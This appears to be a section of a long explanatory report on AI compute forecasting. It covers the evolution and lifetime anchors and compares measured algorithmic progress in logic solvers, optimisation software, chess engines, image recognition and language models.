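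*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay by the blogger Meandering Moose, argues for a much higher estimate. It argues that counting the brain's calculations makes sense for a person's lifetime, because they change the brain itself. Evolution changes DNA, and an animal's thoughts affect that process only by helping the animal survive and breed, as its heart and gut also do. The essay concludes that there is no reason to count neurons alone, and that a true upper bound would have to simulate life down to its molecules. It assumes 10^28 atoms per person, 10^10 people, a further factor of 10^6 for everything else, and one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, these multiply to 10^60 FLOP. The essay gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt take to be a typo.

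The evolutionary search only requires an environment in which cleverer creatures do better, which could be much simpler than a simulation of every molecule on Earth. Nobody knows how much simpler, and Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the question before giving up.

### What a designer could leave out

Evolution did not aim at intelligence, so much of its computation did nothing to produce it. Cotra gives the example of population size. Food and space determine how many worms there are, but a programmer could choose far fewer. A population of 10^15 instead of 10^21 would cut the computation needed for the nervous systems by a factor of a million, although fewer animals produce fewer useful mutations, so the search might take longer. A programmer could also skip the long periods in which nothing relevant happened.

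Natural selection also loses many useful mutations by chance. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* notes that the process is simple enough for biologists to calculate how inefficient it is. By a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation that gives its carrier 3% more offspring has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a large population. An artificial test for the ability researchers want could be much more reliable.

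Existing programs suggest that training could require far less computation than evolution did. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a high level, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. The worms perform that much computation in a hundredth of a second, and as much as GPT-4's training run in about two seconds. Cotra observed that if today's training methods were only as efficient as natural selection, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. The abilities of these programs are good evidence that designed training beats evolution by many orders of magnitude at perception, games and language, but they don't show the same for whatever else human intelligence requires.

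A rich environment could raise the estimate by up to about eight orders of magnitude, and bad luck could raise it by six. A designer's shortcuts could plausibly lower it by as much or more. The shortcuts probably outweigh the increases, because the programmer chooses both the size of the population and the detail of the environment. But nobody has measured any of these quantities for human-level intelligence, so 10^41 is better treated as a central guess than as a safe upper limit.

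### Why a designed process might cost something quite different

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* distinguishes an inner algorithm, which the brain runs to take in sensations and control the body, from an outer one, natural selection, which edits the inner algorithm through the genome. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has a similar structure, with a training procedure that adjusts the network from outside. But because developers can write a learning algorithm themselves, the essay argues against expecting them to rely on an outer search to find the entire inner algorithm, as evolution did. If they write it themselves, the computing power they need may be unrelated to the amount needed to find one blindly.

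Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that developers already use compute very differently from evolution. An animal's learning largely disappears when it dies, and only its genes carry over, so almost all the learning that took place during evolution was lost. Developers use small models to tune the training procedure, then train one large model that keeps what it learns, rather than dividing their compute among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs.

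These objections rule out the anchor as a prediction of how much compute advanced AI will need, but it can still serve as an upper bound, because a wasteful method that works shows that the goal is attainable with that much compute. This bound is of little help to a forecaster, since making up for all the missing ideas with compute, though possible in principle, could take 14 orders of magnitude more than anyone has used.

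### One lifetime instead of all of evolution

Cotra also calculated the compute used in one person's development, which she calls the lifetime anchor. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI wrote in a summary of her report that this anchor covers part of the life of one human out of the roughly 100 billion who have ever lived, while the evolution anchor covers every animal with neurons.

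The raw figure is clearly not enough for present methods. GPT-4's training run was about 20 times as large, and GPT-4 fell well short of people at most intellectual work. Cotra had already raised the median to about 10^27 FLOP for several reasons:

- Artificial systems need much more experience than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a human reader about 100 lifetimes, and AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 10,000.
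- Human technology usually costs far more to make than its natural counterpart, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 in the comparisons she used.
- Babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, objects and language that a machine would first have to acquire.

She then ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already used and gave less probability to those they could easily have afforded, since someone would probably have built such a system if it were that cheap. This moved the median to about 10^28. Even so, she gave the lifetime anchor only a 5% weight in her forecast, compared with 10% for the evolution anchor.

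The two raw figures both describe the production of an adult human mind, but they assume different starting points. A child begins with a brain whose structure and ways of learning evolution had already produced. Someone with a learning method that good would need about 10^24 FLOP, while someone who knew only how to vary designs and select among them would need about 10^41. On these numbers, the better method reduces the computing power needed by a factor of 10^17, far more than any gain from algorithms that researchers have measured.

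The true value of the method is probably lower, because some of evolution's waste is unrelated to how well brains learn. If a programmer could cut the compute by six orders of magnitude just by simulating fewer worms, a brain-like learning method would account for at most the remaining factor of 10^11. The gain could also arrive gradually. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's forecast, thinks the compute needed for training lies somewhere between that of evolution and that of a human childhood. According to the wiki page *Bio Anchors*, he expects new approaches to move AI from the evolution figure towards the childhood one. Current training is already part of the way there, since it achieves much more than natural selection with the same compute, but it still needs many lifetimes of data.

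The lifetime anchor gives some support to McCarthy's old complaint that computers were fast enough but nobody knew how to program them. If the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP uses 500 times the computation a brain performs in 32 years. In that case, a method exists in nature that produces human intelligence with less computation than developers already buy, given the starting point evolution supplied. At the highest published estimate for the brain, however, a lifetime takes 7 × 10^30 FLOP, about 14,000 times as much as that training run.

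## Old problems re-run with newer algorithms and newer machines

Researchers can run old and new programs on old and new computers for tasks such as logic puzzles, scheduling, chess and image recognition. If the task stays fixed, they can measure what better algorithms contributed by comparing old and new programs on one computer, and what better hardware contributed by running the same program on two computers. Nobody can test the biological estimates this way, because evolution and childhood can't be re-run.

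### Logic solvers on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, applied this design to satisfiability, the true-or-false problem that Guerzhoy used as an example. They ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 Pentium III and a 2019 server. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table shows how many problems at least one of the three solvers from each period solved, with the average for a single solver in brackets.

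| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 (53) | 124 (80) |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 (94) | 198 (191) |

On the main count, two decades of improvements in hardware and in algorithms each added 37 problems to the number solved. Together they added 111, so about a third of the gain needed both. On the averages, better algorithms added 41 problems and better hardware added 27. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, but warned that other problems or solvers might give a different result.

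The new machine helped some solvers much more than others. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 solver competition, solved the most problems on the new machine, 195, but only 77 on the old one, where a solver from 2016 solved 106. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it to modern hardware. If so, running today's software on an old computer understates what today's knowledge could have achieved there, because nobody has used that knowledge to write a program suited to that computer.

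### Mathematical programming

A linear program is a problem of finding the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost of a delivery schedule, within limits on weighted sums of the variables. In a mixed-integer program, some variables, such as the number of lorries to send, must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder.

*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared the best solvers from around 2001 and from 2020 on the same modern PC. Better algorithms made linear programs about 9 times faster to solve and mixed-integer programs about 50 times faster. Separate tests ran the same code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern PC, and found that the newer hardware was about 20 times faster. The total speed-up was therefore about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

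The factor of 50 covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems, out of 339, that both generations could solve within a day. In the newest collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even with a day on the modern PC. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average for those 149. Koch and colleagues declined to calculate a speed-up that included the failures, because the result depends almost entirely on how they are scored. On that collection, a time limit of one hour gives a factor of 37, and a limit of 24 hours gives 335. If each failure counts as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, the factor is 8,125.

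Giving the old mixed-integer solvers twelve times as much computing time, 24 hours instead of 2, let them solve only 14 more problems. The old linear-programming solvers could eventually finish every test problem that the new ones could, given enough memory. For linear programs, about nine times the computation can therefore replace twenty years of progress. Nobody knows how much computation the old solvers would need for most of the mixed-integer problems.

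Koch and colleagues also described how progress on a single problem usually goes. A better algorithm makes the problem solvable for the first time, then better algorithms and hardware both reduce the solution time. Once the problem is easy, any further gains come mostly from hardware. For example, no solver could solve one linear program with 29 million variables in 2008. In 2009 it took 139 days, and a later computer with 88 cores solved it in 16.5 hours. That 200-fold speedup doesn't include the initial step from unsolvable to solvable. Tests on easy problems miss this step and so make algorithms look stagnant.

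Estimates for mixed-integer programming as a whole differ enormously. The factor of 50 over twenty years is 22% a year. Hernandez and Brown reported a doubling every 13 months over 21 years, or about 90% a year, from a benchmark of 1,892 problems designed by Robert Bixby. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold gain from software alone between 1991 and 2015. Bixby ran Gurobi, which sells mixed-integer programming solvers, and Hernandez and Brown noted that he had an incentive to show large gains. His benchmark also covers the 1990s and counts each failure as 30,000 seconds, whereas Koch and colleagues excluded failures.

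Gains can also come long after the ideas behind them. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) describes a chart by Bixby in which one software release brought an almost tenfold speed-up. In that release, programmers added cutting planes, extra constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. The theory was decades old, and Bixby labelled the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

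Better algorithms have also started to limit the benefit of new hardware. New processors mostly add cores, which can examine many branches of a search at once, but better algorithms leave fewer branches to examine. Koch and colleagues found in 2020 that no leading solver used graphics chips, the hardware behind modern AI. However, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that solvers now use them increasingly well for linear programs.

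### Chess

Chess players' Elo ratings predict their results against one another. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64% of the available game points. Garry Kasparov was rated about 2,850 when he lost to Deep Blue in 1997.

Michael Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), imitated old computers by limiting how many positions a modern program, Stockfish 8, could examine. He estimated that the program would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz home computer from 1994, whereas Deep Blue had needed 30 processors and 480 specialised chess chips. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, he used measurements of Stockfish's actual speed on old processors and revised the date to 1997. Home-computer programs of the time reached that level only around 2006, so better algorithms made up for about ten years of hardware progress.

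The value of computing power depended heavily on how much the program already had. Halving it from 17.5 million positions per move lowered Stockfish's rating by 14 points, while halving it from about 8,500 positions lowered it by 335. The amount of computing power needed to match a better algorithm in chess therefore depends on the level of play.

*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), also by Hippke, reports the reverse test. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Affordable processors became about 8 times faster in those years. With 8 times the computation, the older program closed half of the rating gap on an independent list, or 30% of the larger gap that Stockfish's own developers report. Hippke had time to test only fast games. In another test, Rebel 6, a much older program, lost all 1,000 games against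 a current Stockfish on the same machine, so the result can't be used to estimate how much extra computation Rebel would have needed.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had asked for these tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He wanted to separate better software in general from software that merely suits bigger computers. His proposal was to pick one old and one new program and measure two quantities:

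- how little computation the new program needs to beat the old one at the old one's usual strength
- how much computation the old program needs to beat the new one at the new one's usual strength

If the old program needs 10,000 times the computation to match the new one, but the new one saves only a factor of 100 when matching the old one, much of the apparent progress is adaptation to faster machines. Hippke used different programs for his two tests, so his results don't separate this adaptation from other improvements in the algorithms.

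Christiano also wanted to exclude knowledge that programmers had extracted from chess with large computers. The factor of 32 doesn't meet that condition. Stockfish has judged positions with a neural network since version 12, and the comparison counts the computation used to play a move but not the computation used to train the network. Some of the apparent improvement in algorithms therefore comes from the computation used in training.

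### Averages across many fields

Chess and optimisation may be unusual. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected evidence on logic solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some kinds of machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and mostly came in small steps that added up to a fairly smooth curve over several years.

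Grace's figures required a lot of judgement. For chess and Go, she estimated how many rating points each doubling of hardware was worth and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. She advised readers to treat the results as optimistic, since people tend to notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, notes that mixed-integer programming attracted attention only after its performance had improved, and that other optimisation problems have improved less consistently.

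Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by using textbooks to choose which problems to study. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that algorithms had outpaced processors "in many areas", but its data covered only linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson listed 113 problems that at least one of 57 textbooks treats as important, and traced every algorithm that reduced the number of steps needed in the worst case. They calculated the gains from theory instead of running programs, so they could start with the first known method for each problem, which was often brute force.

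About half of the problems showed little or no improvement. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced a method whose running time grew exponentially. How the rest compared with hardware depended on the size of the input:

| Size of input | Problems on which algorithms improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement for the median problem |
|---|---|---|
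| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

The total gain for finding a point's nearest neighbour in a data set was about 15-fold with a hundred points and about four million-fold with a hundred million. AI training uses very large amounts of data, so the gain at the largest size may be the most relevant. But Sherry and Thompson counted only exact algorithms with guaranteed answers, while neural networks give approximate answers with no guarantee.

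They found that progress on individual problems came in large, infrequent jumps, whereas Grace's curves were smooth. Both can be right, because many of the smooth curves average over hundreds of problems that jump at different times. Hernandez and Brown partly attributed the steady improvement in Bixby's benchmark to this averaging. A forecaster waiting for one particular improvement, such as whatever advanced AI may still lack, shouldn't expect progress to be as smooth as the average.

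### Image recognition since AlexNet

Hernandez and Brown ran the same kind of test on neural networks, with AlexNet as the baseline. AlexNet's top five predictions included the correct label for 79.1% of the images in ImageNet. Hernandez and Brown re-trained later networks from published code and counted the FLOP each one needed to reach that accuracy.

Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip improvement, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period. The most efficient network, EfficientNet, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half the computation per pass. Hernandez and Brown credited changes including sparser connections, shortcuts that carry signals past some layers, and an automated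 search for good designs. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, had by itself cut the compute needed for a different accuracy target by a factor of 14.

The exact figure depends on some arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have made the gain 30-fold. A smoother schedule for adjusting the later networks often raised their measured gains by a factor of two to four. Only AlexNet had been tuned for this level of accuracy, so more tuning of the later networks could only increase the gain.

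The compute needed for other tasks fell at similar or faster rates. It fell tenfold in four years for reaching a higher accuracy on ImageNet, and by a factor of 61 in three years for matching a translation system. All of these tasks had attracted heavy investment and seen obvious progress, and Hernandez and Brown thought the same techniques might give only small gains on some reasoning tasks. In her forecast, Cotra nevertheless started with their halving time and lengthened it.

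### GPT-2 at one six-hundredth of the cost

OpenAI trained the language model GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, estimates that the training cost about $43,000. Seven years later, a model trained with his small program nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests after three hours of training on eight H100 chips, for $73. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600, or by half every nine months.

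Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggested how the factor might divide:

- 6 from cheaper hardware
- 5 from better learning algorithms
- 2.5 from optimisation, meaning code that makes fuller use of particular chips
- 8 from better training data

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat trains on a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Byrnes offered the split as one that would fit his wider view, but said he was not an expert and hadn't checked the details.

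Byrnes's figure for hardware looks too low. A TPU v3 performs at most about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an H100 about 10^15. At Karpathy's prices of $8 per chip-hour for the TPU v3 and about $3 for the H100, the cost of an operation fell by a factor of about 22. That leaves a factor of about 27 for algorithms, optimisation and data together, compared with Byrnes's 100. A factor of 27 in seven years is a halving about every 18 months. This is close to the AlexNet rate, but that rate excludes gains from better data because every network learned from the same images. On either calculation, better learning algorithms alone probably account for a modest part of the gain.

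### Breakthroughs before the starting point

GPT-2 was already a transformer, the network design from 2017 that nearly all language models still use, so the nanochat comparison leaves out the effect of switching to transformers, just as the ImageNet comparison leaves out AlexNet's own advance. Byrnes thinks the switch made a huge difference, and that further improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have added less than a factor of ten.

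The logic solvers are a rare case in which somebody also tested programs that predate the breakthrough, clause learning. All six solvers in the main comparison use this technique, which dates from the late 1990s. When such a solver reaches a dead end, it identifies which choices caused it and records a new condition to avoid repeating the mistake elsewhere. Earlier solvers just backed up and tried the next option. One of these, Satz, solved 7 of the 200 problems on the 1999 machine and 9 on the 2019 machine. Grasp, one of the six, solved 73 on the 1999 machine, so twenty years of hardware improvements did not come close to making up for the lack of clause learning in Satz.

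Fichte and colleagues also tested programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented both methods in the same plain style. His clause-learning program solved 31 problems on the old machine. His simple backtracking program solved only 4 on the new one, but 45 when a second program simplified the problems first. New hardware could therefore substitute for clause learning in this case, but only when combined with a different algorithmic improvement.

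## Rates of algorithmic progress estimated from released models

Retraining old language models at modern scale is expensive, so most estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress come from models already released. Researchers collect each model's date, training compute and performance, then work out how much of the improvement is not explained by growth in compute. Some fit a scaling law with an extra term for the date. Others pick a level of performance and track how the smallest amount of compute used to reach it changes over time.

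### A scaling law with a term for time

Most later work starts from the estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They gathered published results from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. They had complete information for 231 models from 2012 to 2023: the publication date, the number of parameters, the amount of training data, and a score for predicting the next token in one of three standard collections of text. The main analysis used at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 models.

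The usual scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, has no date in it. Ho and colleagues replaced the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, with "effective" quantities that grow as methods improve:

N_eff = N × e^(a·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b·(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The rates a and b describe how quickly better methods stretch parameters and data. The calculation then has four steps:

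1. Put the effective quantities into the scaling law. Ho and colleagues left out the floor, E, because their data could not pin it down.
2. Find the constants that fit the models best. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit.
3. Add a and b. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate a + b.
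4. Convert the sum into a halving time, which is ln 2 / (a + b) years.

The fitted constants give a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.9. Better methods therefore made each parameter worth about 6% more every year and each token about 2.5 times as much, multiplying effective compute by about 2.6 a year. Repeated fits to resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, or growth of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3 to 1.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study.

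The estimated split of progress between parameters and data means little. Neither time effect is reliably different from zero, and fits with a larger effect for one have a smaller effect for the other, so only the sum of the two is stable.

If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, effective compute grows by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years. Ho and colleagues give a factor of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, but they caution that no comparison in their data shows a gain of even 10,000. Observing one would have required training an early kind of model with an enormous amount of compute, which nobody did. The gain appears much smaller at very small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates from experiments that it is about 7.9 times for models comparable to a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP.

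### Dividing the credit between compute and algorithms

Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. Multiplied by the factor of 22,000, this makes effective compute about 22 billion times larger. Physical compute accounts for six of the ten orders of magnitude in that increase.

Ho and colleagues also divided up the improvement in the models' predictions using Shapley values, a technique from game theory that adds the contributing factors in every possible order and averages each one's contribution. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. The share attributed to algorithms shrank over time, from about 41% between a simple recurrent network of 2012 and an LSTM (a recurrent network with a better memory) of 2016 to about 7% between an early transformer of 2018 and GPT-3.

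These data show no sign that algorithms improved more slowly after 2018, but developers increased their compute much faster. The share of progress credited to algorithms therefore depends as much on spending as on ideas. If compute had stayed constant, the same algorithms would have received all the credit.

The transformer is the closest thing to a conceptual insight in these data. Ho and colleagues added a constant to their formula that lowers the error of every transformer by the same proportion, and found a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. By this estimate, the switch to transformers was a fairly modest step, equal on a logarithmic scale to about 20% of all algorithmic gains since 2014, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. But the constant makes the gain almost the same at every scale, 6.6 at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2 at 10^25, so Ho and colleagues could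 not test whether transformers benefit much more from large amounts of compute. They also did not control for the length of text each model could take into account, and transformers may have a larger advantage on long passages.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting text is a narrow measure of ability, and most benchmarks stop being informative within a year or two because the best models score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. Its formula gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and predicts the model's score on the benchmark from the difference between the two. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5.

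They then related capability, C, to training compute, F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Developers have usually increased compute and improved their methods at the same time, which makes k hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same recipe. They had enough data for three Meta families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so their main estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year.

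The estimated rate depends heavily on those twelve models. With the same yearly rise in b, a k of 0.20, as in LLaMA 2, gives a rate of 4.4 times a year, while a k of 0.12, as in LLaMA 3.1, gives 12 times a year. When Ho and colleagues recalculated everything separately for each model family, they got rates of 4, 5 and 20 times a year, with intervals that together run from 1 to 50. They could not explain why LLaMA 3.1 differs so much.

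Other methods applied to the same scale gave other answers:

- An ordinary regression of capability on compute and date gave 20 times a year, with an interval from 7 to 40.
- Tracking the least compute that reached each of ten narrow bands of capability gave anything from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10.
- Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gave 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models counted as the frontier. This method probably understates progress, because it credits compute with some of what better methods did.

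### Catching up with an existing model

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) preferred the direct method and set out to measure how quickly developers match an existing capability with less compute. He distinguished this catch-up progress from frontier progress, which is the improvement that better methods bring to the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because a strong model can generate training data for weaker ones and its existence proves that the goal is attainable.

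Scher measured performance with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. For index scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on, he found each model that had reached the score with less training compute than any before it, and drew a line through these models. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most put the factor at 57, which he rounded to 60 for his title. His overall estimate, which also draws on earlier studies, was a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

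Estimates for individual scores were much more erratic. At a score of 45, the compute required apparently fell 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached that score with a very large amount of compute and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less. Methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week. At a score of 50, the estimated rate was only 2-fold a year, based on two models.

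Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, argued that such a wide spread showed the method to be unreliable, and suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B accounted for the result. When Scher removed both models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that part of his objection. He still thought the method exaggerated catch-up, because developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks and newer models often use much more computation to answer.

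Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on benchmarks. At that rate, the training compute needed for a given level of performance would fall about 40-fold a year. But the newer model generates many more tokens for each answer, so it needs more compute to run despite its smaller size, which offsets part of the saving in training compute.

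Scher and Shah differed less in their forecasts than in their arguments. As of September 2025, the most efficient model with a score of 65 had taken 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. For September 2026, Scher predicted about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold fall, and Shah predicted about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Shah added that such a fall would overstate what he meant by algorithmic progress.

### A lower estimate from the length of tasks

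The organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used this measure to estimate how much training compute alone contributes to the time horizon. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where training methods stay nearly constant, and found that the time horizon rises with compute at a similar rate in both. From this result and a theoretical model built mainly for forecasting, they estimated that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year.

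They had only two model families, inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and saw the gains from compute level off somewhat in the largest models. Epoch AI's list of estimates gives their interval as 2 to 40. It also widens the 2024 study's interval to between 1.5 and 64, after a recalculation with updated data that left the central estimate unchanged.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given |
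|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Predicting text, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, within families | Combined benchmarks | 6 times | 1–50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, regression | Combined benchmarks | 20 times | 7–40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least compute | Combined benchmarks | 10 times | 2–400 |
| Scher, overall view | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 20 times | 2–200 |
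| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5 times | 2–40 |

The higher figures mostly come from recent models and include some gains from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or a reasoning model. The 2024 study deliberately excludes those gains, so its figure could be right for the first stage of training but too low for progress as a whole.

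### Missing and misleading data

Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers must estimate it or leave the model out. Errors matter most when a method looks for the model that used the least compute at each capability level, because a model whose compute is underestimated can wrongly appear to be that model. An early version of Scher's analysis put algorithmic progress at about 200 times a year, until he found mistakes in the figures for a couple of models.

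Distillation causes a more fundamental problem. A developer who distils a model trains a small "student" on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the usual count of training compute includes only the student. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than thirty-fold. The gain is real for someone who already has the teacher, but it does not help a developer who wants to surpass the best existing model with the same compute, because no teacher exists at that level. Savings from distillation should therefore count for much less than their size suggests when judging whether better methods can replace compute on the way to advanced AI.

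Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate for this reason, but companies rarely disclose which models they have distilled. Adding the suspected distilled models back lowered the estimate only from 6× to 5× a year. Scher kept distilled models in, arguing that developers who are catching up will use whatever models exist.

Figures for post-training compute are even harder to find. Scher thought it was less than a tenth of the total for most of the models in his data and safe to ignore. But some recent reasoning models, such as Grok 4, used a great deal, so leaving it out makes them look more efficient than they are.

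Developers may also have improved models most on the skills that benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues tested this by estimating capabilities separately from benchmarks that leading companies report and from benchmarks that they do not. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to less than three months of progress at the frontier, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is mildly reassuring, but neither set of benchmarks shows how models perform in ordinary work.

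### If better laboratories choose different amounts of compute

Under the 2024 formula, all developers have equally good algorithms on any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this is false and can distort the result, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

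The distortion can go either way. If the developers with the best methods also use the most data, the fit attributes some of the gains from their methods to data and understates algorithmic progress. If developers with better methods use less data because they can stay ahead without it, models trained on less data do surprisingly well, so the fit understates the value of data and overstates algorithmic progress. Whitfill simulated this using the real dates and data sizes from the 2024 study and set the true rate of improvement at 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between the amount of data and the quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

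To estimate the size of the error, Whitfill compared exponents. The exponent that describes the benefit of more data is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where methods stay fixed, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is the yearly effect of better methods divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small makes the growth rate nine times too high. Dividing the growth rate, which is the logarithm of the yearly factor, by nine would reduce a factor of 3 a year to about 1.13 and the total gain of 22,000 to about 3. Whitfill called this a first-pass argument because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

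One such reason probably explains most of the gap. The experimental exponent describes how fast the removable part of the error falls, while the exponents in the 2024 study describe the whole error, because its formula has no floor. In the earlier example with 10 billion parameters, which used constants from controlled experiments, making both the model and its data ten times larger lowered the loss by 10%. The exponents in the 2024 study imply a fall of 9% to 15%, so the two formulas predict roughly similar gains from extra compute at that scale. Ho and colleagues did report similar exponents when they included a floor, but they could not estimate the floor well from their data.

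The Rosetta Stone results also suggest a smaller error than Whitfill's factor of nine. The regression on compute and date, which is open to Whitfill's objection, estimated progress at 20 times a year. The comparison of models within a family, which largely avoids the objection when estimating the effect of compute, gave 6 times a year. If selection bias accounts for the whole difference, it inflated the logarithmic growth rate by a factor of about 1.7. The intervals overlap, so this is only suggestive, but a factor of nine looks more like an extreme case than a likely correction.

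### A best guess of ten times a year

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the Rosetta Stone paper, reviewed the evidence in the 2026 Epoch AI essay on software progress. He called Whitfill's criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own work and said the evidence in general was shoddy. His best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

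He expected a fast rate partly because different approaches all find that the compute requirement falls several-fold a year, and he doubted that this was a coincidence. Individual comparisons also suggest a fast rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for instance, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies a rate of 2 to 5 times a year. His guess is higher because it also covers post-training, where early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some mathematics and science tests.

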